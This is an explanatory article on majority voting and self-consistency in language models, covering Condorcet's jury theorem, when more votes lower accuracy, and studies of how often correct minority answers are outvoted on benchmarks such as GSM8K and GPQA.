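# Majority agreement as a sign of reliability in AI systems, and the correct minority answers it discards

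## When does a majority answer point to the truth?

Majority agreement is a common test of reliability in artificial intelligence. A large language model, a program trained to generate text, picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Developers therefore run the question many times and return the most common answer. Three other methods use the same idea. Developers who train models on human preferences use reward models to score responses, and some combine the scores of several reward models so that a high score from one counts for less when the others disagree. People who prepare training data apply outlier filters, which remove examples that differ from the rest or have labels to which a model assigns a low probability. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a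 program then combines the final answers, usually by a vote.

Each of these methods can discard an answer that is correct but rare. How much this matters depends on how often the most common answer is wrong. For voting over repeated answers, there is a good deal of mathematics on when that happens.

In this field, "majority vote" usually means returning the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half the votes (strictly, a plurality vote). Self-consistency means sampling several solutions to one question from a single model and returning the majority vote over their final answers. Coverage, often written as pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of k outputs is correct. A system would get this score if it had a perfect verifier, where a verifier is anything that checks an answer by means other than counting votes. A correct minority is a correct answer that appears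 among the outputs but has fewer votes than a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question ten times, giving 40 five times, 44 three times and two other numbers once each. If the right answer is 44, the question counts towards coverage, but the majority vote is wrong and 44 is a correct minority.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to generate one solution by taking the most probable next word at every step. They instead sampled 40 solutions at random and chose the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from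 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its own solution did no better, reaching at most 74.1%.

Counting answers may help because, as Wang and colleagues hypothesized, correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A problem with one right answer has many wrong ones, and mistakes may scatter among them. The hypothesis is as much about wrong answers as right ones, and it can hold for one question and fail for another.

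### Condorcet's jury theorem

The formal case for voting is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that must choose between two verdicts, one of them correct. Let there be *n* jurors, with *n* odd to rule out ties, and let each be right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that more than half of them are right is

$$P(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

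where each term is the chance that exactly *k* jurors are right. Condorcet's theorem is that if *p* is above one half, this probability rises as the jury grows and approaches 1.

The majority's accuracy can rise quickly as the group grows. If each voter is right with probability *p* = 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability 0.648. For larger groups, List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate 0.753 with 11 voters, 0.926 with 51 and 0.979 with 101. The rise is much slower when *p* = 0.51, where even 1,001 voters reach only 0.737. When *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each of 101 voters is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single voter.

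Adding two voters to an existing jury shows why one half is the dividing line. They can change the outcome only if the vote was decided by one. Either the correct side was one vote behind and both new voters are right, or it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. The first case is more likely when *p* is above one half, and the second is more likely when *p* is below it.

The theorem assumes that jurors are independent and that each is more likely than not to be right, and these two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, they all tend to err at once. One can restore independence by holding the shared circumstances fixed, because once we know that this witness lied, one juror's mistake doesn't make another's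 more likely. But competence then has to hold in those circumstances too, and jurors facing a convincing liar are probably wrong more often than right, even though they may well be competent on average over all trials.

In self-consistency, repeated samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution of answers. Whether the majority is likely to be right therefore depends on whether the model has a better than even chance of answering that particular question correctly. A model that gets 70% of a benchmark right has a better than even chance on average, but its chance on a given question may be below one half. Across a whole benchmark the votes will look correlated, because they tend to be right together on some questions and wrong together on others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna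 and Bertalanič, 2026) points out that, for samples from a single model, this correlation measures only how much difficulty varies between questions.

### More than two possible answers

Most questions that people put to language models have more than two possible answers, and the correct one can be the likeliest winner even if each voter's probability of choosing it is well below one half. List and Goodin proved that if each voter chooses among several options with fixed probabilities, and the correct option is more probable than each wrong one, then the correct option is the likeliest winner and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. For example, if the correct option has probability 0.3 and four wrong ones have 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the correct option wins outright with probability 0.360 among 11 voters and 0.980 among 301.

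With unlimited samples from a language model, a majority vote returns the correct answer only if that answer is the model's most likely one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) contrasts two questions as the number of samples grows. Coverage rises to 1 on both, since any answer with nonzero probability eventually turns up. The vote's accuracy rises to 1 on the question whose most likely answer is correct and falls to 0 on the other. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of self-consistency therefore converges to the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right. The paper's name for this limit is the "modal ceiling", after the mode, the most frequent value.

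How many samples does it take to get there? That depends on the lead of the most likely answer over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound. If a question has *m* possible answers and the lead is γ, then *K* votes return the most likely answer with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

With four possible answers and a lead of 30 percentage points, 100 votes are enough for a guarantee of about 97%. With a lead of 10 points, the same guarantee requires 900 votes, because the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead.

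Taking more votes makes it more certain which answer the model favours, whether or not that answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" because it removes random sampling error but not the model's systematic bias. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that the share of votes for the winning answer converges to the probability that the model gives its favourite answer, and that in small samples the share overstates this probability on average. Ninety percent agreement over many samples is therefore a good estimate of how often the model gives that answer. Using it to judge whether the answer is correct requires some further reason to think that this model's favourite answers to questions of this kind are correct.

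Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the gap between coverage and voting by running 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 independent copies. On GSM8K, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the figures were 29.7% and 47.1%. Voting closed almost none of this gap. A calculation that assumed only that the copies answered each question independently predicted the vote's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

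This seems inconsistent with the 18 points that Wang and colleagues gained on the same GSM8K problems, but differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the final answer first and a brief rationale afterwards, so for most of their models the votes did not come from different lines of reasoning. They also sampled with less randomness. Voting helps most when the correct answer is already the most likely one but single samples often miss it, and writing out the reasoning before answering seems to create those conditions for many grade-school problems.

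### How the wrong answers spread

The condition compares the correct answer with the most common wrong answer, so the outcome depends as much on whether the wrong responses agree with each other as on the share of correct responses.

In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) describe a pool of 20 responses to one question, of which eight give the same correct answer and 12 are wrong. Nine responses are drawn at random without replacement and put to a majority vote, with ties broken at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

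In the first case, the pool contains only two answers, so the correct one needs at least five of the nine votes, and a draw of nine from a pool that is 40% correct seldom contains five correct responses. In the second case, no wrong answer can get more than one vote, so two correct responses are enough to win, and nearly every draw contains two. Even a draw with a single correct response has a one-in-nine chance of producing the right answer through the tie-break. Coverage is the same in both cases, with 99.9% of draws containing at least one correct response.

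The same contrast holds with unlimited votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) compares two kinds of three-option question that the model answers correctly equally often. If the model is right 40% of the time and the other 60% of its answers fall on one wrong option, the winning answer from three votes is correct with probability 0.352, and this probability approaches zero as more votes are added. If the 60% is split evenly between two wrong options, the probability is 0.424 with three votes and approaches one as more are added.

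A true-or-false question is the worst case here because every wrong vote goes to the same answer. Wrong answers to a numerical question have much more room to scatter, and in practice mistakes do scatter somewhat. Gui and colleagues analysed about 1.4 million stored responses from 24 configurations of recent reasoning models, on graduate-level multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics. They compared the accuracy of a nine-vote majority with a stricter score, the share of cases in which more than half of the votes are correct. Majority accuracy can exceed the stricter score only when a correct answer wins with less than half the votes because the wrong votes are split. Across 104 combinations of model and task, the median excess was 5.78 percentage points. That is a real benefit, but far smaller than the 77 points that separate the two extremes in the pool of 20. The amount of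 scatter can also change within a single model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode makes two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to coincide.

Evaluators often record which responses were right but not what the wrong answers were. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, Gui and colleagues showed that such a record leaves the accuracy of a nine-vote majority uncertain by between 16 and 33 points, depending on the model. This uncertainty is comparable to the differences between the models tested.

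### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists monotonic improvement in accuracy with the number of samples as a key property of self-consistency. This follows from Condorcet's theorem for a two-option question that the model answers correctly more than half the time, but it can be false for a collection of questions.

For example, every question in one of Liu's populations has two options. The model is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%. Condorcet's formula gives the accuracy of the majority vote on each group, and the overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

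| Votes | Easier questions (60%) | Harder questions (40%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.628 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.610 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

Overall accuracy climbs by three points, peaks at five votes, and then slides back to where it started. Nothing reverses within either group. The easier questions improve at every step and the harder ones get worse at every step. What changes is which movement is larger, and Liu's analysis turns on the formula for the effect of two more votes on a question that the model gets right with probability *p*:

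$$P(n+2) - P(n) = \binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

This is the close-vote argument from the jury theorem in symbols. The last factor determines whether accuracy rises or falls: it rises if *p* is above one half and falls if *p* is below. The middle factor determines how long accuracy keeps changing. Each further pair of votes brings in another factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 on the easier questions and 0.21 on the harder ones, so the gains shrink faster than the losses. The first extra pair adds 5.8 points to overall accuracy through the easier questions and takes away 3.4 through the harder ones. The second adds 2.8 and takes away 2.1. From the third pair on, the loss is larger than the gain, though only slightly at first. Accuracy settles slowly on questions near 50%, so late in the process only those questions are still changing.

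The last row of the table shows 60.0% accuracy both with one vote and with a very large number of votes. This average hides the effect of voting, because the gain on one group of questions exactly offsets the loss on the other. With that many votes, the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, where a single answer is right three times in ten. The model still produces correct answers to these harder questions, but they are nearly always outvoted. In 21 samples, at least one is correct 99.9% of the time, while the vote is correct 2.6% of the time.

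Results on a real benchmark are similar. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from the small model Qwen2.5-7B on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options. Voting over all 64 raised average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Bahuguna had fixed the hypotheses in advance and reserved 151 questions to test them. On those questions, average accuracy was 0.318 with either one vote or 64, and accuracy fell on 60.3% of them.

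These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because Bahuguna counts any decline, however small. A question that falls from 3% to zero counts the same as the worst case, which lost 47 points. The Qwen model is also small and weak by current standards. Still, the theory predicts such declines, and they are not limited to Qwen. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts questions by difficulty and reports that voting helps on the easy ones and is neutral or harmful on the hard ones. On the GPQA questions that were hardest for GPT-4.1 mini, single samples were right about 5% of the time, and voting lowered accuracy by 5 points, to about zero.

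Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had already reported that accuracy rose and then fell with more votes when GPT-3.5 answered real high-school physics questions. They attributed this to the mix of easy and hard questions, and showed that a small number of questions with known answers can be enough to estimate the best number of votes. Some labelled data is hard to avoid, because the accuracy of a single sample does not determine how accuracy will change as votes are added. Liu constructs five populations that all start at 75% accuracy. One stays there, one falls towards 67%, one rises and then falls towards 70%, and one dips before climbing to 79%. In the fifth, the model is always right on about half the questions and right 51% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy approaches 100%, but so slowly that it is only about 76% after 21 votes.

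In most published tests, accuracy rises with more votes. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, studied 11 models on four hard mathematics and science benchmarks, with at least 80 responses per question, and describe declines as the exception. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* finds that the error over whole datasets follows power-law patterns. This fits Liu's result for questions whose difficulty spreads smoothly across the 50% line, where halving the remaining distance to the limit takes, in the worst case, four times as many votes.

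However, a steadily rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu proves that for two-option questions, accuracy never falls as votes are added if, at every distance from 50%, there are at least as many questions the model is more likely to get right as questions it is more likely to get wrong. For example, if the model is right with probability 0.7 on 70% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 30%, accuracy rises with every pair of votes, from 58% towards 70%, even though the vote ends up always wrong on that 30%.

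## How often is the minority answer right?

The answer depends on what one counts. The share of all questions on which a minority answer is correct is the most that a perfect rule for overturning votes could add to accuracy. The share of only those questions on which the outputs disagreed gives the chance that a minority answer is right when someone sees a disagreement and doesn't know the answer. One can also count outputs instead of questions, which gives the chance that a given dissenting output is right.

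Counting questions and counting outputs can give very different figures for how often the minority is right. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows all the votes for one question. A model answered "Who is the author of Intensity?" 99 times. Stephen King got 47 votes, Dean Koontz, who wrote the novel, got 42, and eight other answers shared the remaining ten. Counted by question, this is one correct minority. Counted by output, 42 of the 52 answers that disagree with the majority are right, or 81%. If Koontz had received one vote and the other 51 had been scattered across wrong answers, the count by question would be the same, but only 2% of the dissenting outputs would be right. Across a whole benchmark, the figure for outputs is usually much lower than 81%, because every dissenting output is wrong on the questions that the majority gets right.

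King's lead of five votes is also small enough that another 99 answers could easily have put Koontz first. More sampling might reverse near-ties like this one, but other correct answers would stay in the minority however many times the model was sampled.

### Two models against one

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) counted disagreements among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, three models from different companies. The models answered alone and then debated for two rounds. Of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, 686 ended with two models against one. The lone model was right on 175 of these, or 25.5% of the splits and 10.0% of all questions.

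He and colleagues count the majority as right in the other 74.5% of splits, but both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two possible answers. Their accuracy figures imply that all three final answers were wrong on about 275 questions, but don't show how many of these were splits and how many were unanimous errors. Depending on how many were splits, the majority was right in about 40% to 74.5% of all splits.

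| Benchmark | Questions | Splits | Lone model right | Share of splits | Share of questions | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 253 | 115 | 54 | 47.0% | 21.3% | 54.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 96 | 33 | 14 | 42.4% | 14.6% | 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 210 | 76 | 21 | 27.6% | 10.0% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K | 137 | 76 | 16 | 21.1% | 11.7% | 70.8% |
| MMLU-STEM | 726 | 236 | 49 | 20.8% | 6.7% | 80.9% |
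| WinoGrande | 332 | 150 | 21 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 84.6% |

The lone model was right most often on the benchmark where the majority was least accurate, and least often where the majority was most accurate. The order in between is less regular, and some of the counts are small. With 14 correct minorities in 33 splits, the true share for ARC-Challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 59%. The majority accuracy of 70.8% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, looks oddly low, because PaLM-540B reached 74.4% by voting in 2022 and these models are much stronger. The 137 questions may be unusually hard, or the software that compared answers may have treated some equivalent ones as different, in which case a few of the 16 correct minorities are artefacts.

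A simple calculation gives a baseline for these shares. Suppose three voters answer a two-option question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The lone voter's share of correct answers among splits is then

$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{3p(1-p)^2+3p^2(1-p)} = 1-p$$

where the first term in the denominator is the chance of one right vote against two wrong ones, and the second is the reverse. If the voters are right 70% of the time, the lone voter is right in 30% of splits. More options lower this share if the wrong answers scatter evenly, because two voters will seldom pick the same wrong option. At the same 70% accuracy, the lone voter is right in 12% of splits with four options and in 4.5% with ten.

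Harder questions raise the baseline, but only up to a point. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the minority answer can be right at most about 22% of the time if voters are independent and equally able and their errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. The measured rate was 47%. Some of the excess may come from differences in ability, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one, and some from the debate, in which one model may have persuaded another to adopt its mistake. But such a large excess is hard to explain unless the models also tended to choose the same wrong options.

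### Many answers from one model

When a single model answers each question many times, the share of questions with a correct minority is coverage minus the accuracy of the majority vote, apart from ties. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides the data needed to calculate this for recent reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition mathematics problems from 20 model configurations. The most accurate configuration was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Its single answers were right 75.56% of the time and its majority vote 78.33%, while coverage was 91.67%. On 16 of the 120 problems, or 13.3%, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote did not select it.

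All 80 answers were right on 52 of the problems, so at most 68 problems produced any disagreement. On ten problems no answer was right, and some of these may have drawn 80 identical wrong answers. The correct answer was therefore in the minority in between 24% and 28% of disagreements. This is close to the figure for three debating models, although 80 samples give a rare answer many more chances to appear than three.

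The gap is wider on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at its high reasoning setting, answered 2,950 of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions (82%) correctly at least once in 80 tries. Using the same stored answers, Gui and colleagues calculated that a nine-vote majority is right 47.66% of the time. They found that increasing the number of votes from nine to 17 adds at most 0.56 percentage points in any of the four configurations tested. If a vote over all 80 answers does only slightly better, about a third of the questions have a correct minority answer.

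Stronger models generally leave less room for correct minorities, because no minority answer can be correct when the majority is. Althoubi measured this without changing the model, by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and drawing eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. A correct minority has less than half the votes, so the share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct is an upper limit on how often one occurs. This share also includes problems where every answer was wrong. Averaged over five benchmarks and both model sizes, the share was 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.4 for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond to a factor of 6.5 for the larger one on a set of school competition problems.

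However, a stronger model also starts to solve problems that a weaker one never solves, and its first correct answers to those problems are likely to be in the minority. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on 186 newer competition problems, and had another model pick the best of the 80 answers to each problem instead of taking a vote. At low effort, the second model failed to choose an available correct answer on 27 problems. This rose to 30 at medium effort, because coverage had jumped from 73% to 92%, and fell to 22 at high effort. Differences this small could be noise, but a rise and then a fall is what one would expect, because correct minorities should be rare both on problems that a model nearly always gets right and on problems that it can't solve at all.

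### Bahuguna's study of voting on hard questions

Bahuguna reported that voting over 64 answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, or 112 of 198. This is almost exactly the share of questions on which a minority of the answers were correct but were outvoted. A vote over all 64 answers is either right or wrong, so accuracy on a question becomes 100% or zero, and it stays the same only if the answers are all right or all wrong. Accuracy therefore falls when a correct answer appears but loses the vote.

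For the second model, Llama-3-8B, the count was 130 of 198, or 65.7%. Its average accuracy still rose, from 27.3% to 31.3%, and Qwen's also rose slightly. The average can rise while most questions get worse because the gains are larger than the losses. When the correct answer wins with 35% of the votes, accuracy on that question rises by 65 points, but when it loses with 10% of the votes, accuracy falls by only 10. The largest gains on single questions were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

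With so many answers to each question, almost every question produces some disagreement, so the rate is about the same whether it is calculated over all questions or only those with disagreement. With three models, counting only the questions with disagreement raised the rate from 10% to 25.5%.

The rates also differed by subject. Qwen's accuracy fell on 67% of the chemistry questions, 50% of the physics questions and 37% of the biology questions, of which there were only 19. Llama's rates for chemistry and physics were similar, at 69% and 67%.

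Bahuguna registered a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the 151 test questions for each model. It did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen (95% confidence interval 53.0% to 68.2%) and 65.6% for Llama (58.3% to 73.5%). The threshold was lenient, because Bahuguna had already found rates of about 47% and 66% on the other 47 questions. Bahuguna also later found that three questions from the exploratory list were in the test set by mistake. Neither point undermines the result, because the lower ends of both intervals are far above one third.

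These losses would matter less if one could tell in advance which questions to vote on. A rule that used the correct answers to choose the best number of votes for each question would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are too high because the same samples are used to choose the number of votes and to score the result. Bahuguna's more cautious estimate is an improvement over a single answer of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. The study then tested whether three signals that need no answer key could achieve this improvement.

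Bahuguna tested the most obvious signal, agreement, with a rule that drew eight answers and accepted the most common one if at least 75% of them agreed on it. Otherwise the rule took a vote over 64. It saved roughly a third of the samples, and its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about a tenth of a point below always voting over 64. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on these questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the majority was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when the winning answer had less than half the votes, though this comparison includes only 35 high-agreement questions. Bahuguna reports having no explanation for the failure.

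The next signal was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and low when it strongly favours one. The rule averaged entropy over the whole response. A typical response had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average almost entirely measured how predictable the prose was. The rule barely changed accuracy compared with voting, even though Bahuguna had picked its threshold on the same questions used to score it, which should have inflated its score.

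Before the test, Bahuguna predicted that neither of these two rules would capture more than 10% of the gain available from choosing correctly between one vote and 64. Both predictions held, but the test of the agreement rule was weak. The estimate for Qwen was 0.8%, with an interval from −89% to 68%, so the data are consistent with either a useless rule or a helpful one.

The last signal uses only the answer token. It is the margin between the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote and that of the next most probable letter. Bahuguna measured it on a new set of 64 answers per question from Qwen. The median margin among dissenting answers corresponded to odds of at least 780 million to one in favour of the letter written, so the model was typically not close to writing a different letter. This was also a registered test, run once on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

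The margin carries some information about correctness. Across the whole benchmark, 82.0% of correct answers and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10 natural-log units (odds of about 22,000 to one). Between correct and incorrect answers to the same question, though, Bahuguna found a difference of −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2. The margin therefore helps a little to tell easier questions from harder ones, but it doesn't help to choose between rival answers to one question, which overturning a vote requires. Bahuguna suggests that the model has already settled on an answer in its reasoning by the time it writes the letter, but this is inferred, because the study didn't observe when the model settled. The study also didn't test a working rule based on the margin, and a more complicated rule might still extract useful information from it.

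A further attempt used a few samples to estimate the best number of votes, following the idea of Chen, Davis and colleagues that the mix of easy and hard questions determines this number. An earlier version of the paper reported success with four and eight samples. When Bahuguna repeated the analysis with 20 random seeds, the result held for only 8 seeds with four samples and 14 with eight, and the current version marks it as unsupported.

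These results come from one benchmark and two small models that don't use extended reasoning. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but one wasn't available through the hosted service and the other two often hit the output limit before giving an answer. The lower rates from Althoubi and from Hariri and colleagues suggest that 56.6% is much too high for stronger models on easier tests. The SuperGPQA figure of about a third suggests that correct minority answers remain common when the questions are hard enough.

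### Correct answers that appear once in a thousand samples

A model may produce a correct answer so rarely that 64 or 80 samples usually miss it. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

which is the formula that *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to forecast coverage. An answer that comes up once in a thousand samples has a 7.7% chance of appearing among 80 and a 63% chance among 1,000. Among 10,000 it is almost certain to appear.

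The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old and weak. On 128 competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. So for roughly one problem in six, the model could find the answer but was unlikely to do so in 100 tries. Selecting an answer by voting or with a reward model hardly improved over the same range, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41% correct. The share of problems on which a correct answer was present but not chosen therefore grew from about 42% to about 57%.

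Much weaker models showed the same pattern. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. But on competitive programming problems, none of the Pythia models produced a correct program in 10,000 attempts.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) retested problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts, which many researchers would record as a success rate of zero. In 128 new attempts at each problem, the model solved about 19.5% of them. If all the problems were equally hard, this would correspond to one correct answer in about 590 attempts. More likely, the set mixes problems the model can't solve with others it solves once in every hundred or few hundred attempts. More sampling would presumably also produce correct answers to some of the 650 SuperGPQA questions that had none in 80 samples.

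The share of questions with a correct minority answer depends on the number of samples as well as on the model and benchmark. It tends to rise with more samples, because coverage keeps rising after the majority answer has settled. The correct minority answers found only with extra samples are also the hardest to use. When the correct answer appears once in a thousand samples, nearly every output that disagrees with the majority may also be wrong.

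### Lucky guesses, unsound reasoning and wrong answer keys

Some of the correct minorities in these counts are due to luck. A model that picks at random among four options, 64 times per question, will almost certainly pick the correct option at least once, but that option will win the vote only about a quarter of the time. About 75% of the questions will therefore have a correct minority. With two options the figure is about 50%, and with ten it is about 90%. Llama-3-8B's single answers on GPQA Diamond were right 27.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and its correct-minority rate of 65.7% isn't far below the 75% expected from guessing. For this reason, Bahuguna treats Qwen, at 34.2%, as the stronger evidence.

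Guessing can also produce the figure for three models. If three voters guess among four options and split two against one, the lone voter is right 25% of the time, close to the 25.5% that He and colleagues observed. Their models were not guessing throughout, since the majority was right on 74.3% of the questions. But the share of splits in which the lone voter is right isn't enough on its own to distinguish informed dissent from luck.

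On other questions, models do worse than random guessing. On SuperGPQA, gpt-oss-20b missed the correct option in all 80 attempts on 650 of 3,600 questions. Choosing at random among ten options would produce fewer than one such question on average. The model consistently favoured wrong options on those questions, rather than being unlucky.

Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model can still guess one correctly in 10,000 samples. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform guessing would find the right one about once in a thousand samples, so a correct answer at that frequency is weak evidence that the model solved the problem. Tasks in which the whole output is checked provide more convincing evidence of rare successes. Brown and colleagues also tested formal proofs, in which a program checks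 every step, and repairs to real software, which had to pass the project's own tests. Coverage also rose on these tasks, and for software repairs it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning, for example when two errors cancel or when the model abandons a calculation and states a plausible number. Most of the counts above check only the final answer against a key, so they count these cases as correct. This inflates the majority's score too, but it probably matters more for rare answers. If one sample in five hundred reaches the right number through flawed reasoning, that barely affects an answer with 60% of the votes, but it could account for every vote for an answer that appears only once in five hundred samples.

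Errors in the answer key can also distort the count in both directions. If most of the outputs give the true answer and a few match a faulty key, those few are wrongly counted as a correct minority. If the majority makes the same mistake as the key, a minority that is actually correct goes uncounted. Llama-3-70B-Instruct couldn't reach full coverage on Brown and colleagues' 128 GSM8K problems because one of the official answers was wrong. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. When He and colleagues examined nine cases in which their classifier had wrongly overturned a majority, they judged that three of the questions had more than one reasonable reading.

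In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists first check whether a question is well posed and its reference solution is correct. If the question passes, they then decide whether the model or the grading software made the mistake. They repair faulty questions where they can in two of the benchmarks and exclude faulty questions from the other benchmarks.

Such checks become more important as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors then comes from faulty answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with numerical answers chosen to be impossible to guess. It ran each agent once in each test condition, so there were no votes to count, and graded only the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web access, initially appeared to get several wrong.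 When the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case the corrected answer matched the model's. That left one failure in 50, on a problem that no other agent solved either.

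## Why do models agree on the same wrong answer?

Agreement among samples of one model mainly shows which answer that model favours. An answer that several different models reach separately deserves more trust, because different models could in principle catch each other's mistakes. It deserves less of this extra trust when the models' errors are correlated. Errors are correlated when samples or models tend to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.

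*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how errors correlate on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Sampling a model again therefore mostly repeated its error on each question, and different models shared part of that error.

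### One model, the same mistake every time

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant drew a set of 50 answers per question, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME competition problems. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of its sets, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent than the smaller one but no more accurate.

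On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. The participants wrote their own prompts, so unlucky wording can't explain most of these errors. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model and benchmark Ding tested, but the relationship was weak.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models. Ding also ran a smaller check on newer Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those, or about 15 questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at high agreement was 20%. Opus 4.7 also has successors, and its overall accuracy of 58% in this check is strangely low. The best model that Josef Chen (2026) tested in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* answered 91% of a set of GPQA questions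 correctly. Some of the 48 answer keys may also be wrong. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D on one question where the key is B. The 36% is therefore probably too high for a strong model on sound questions, but it does suggest that models newer than GPT-4.1 still have the problem.

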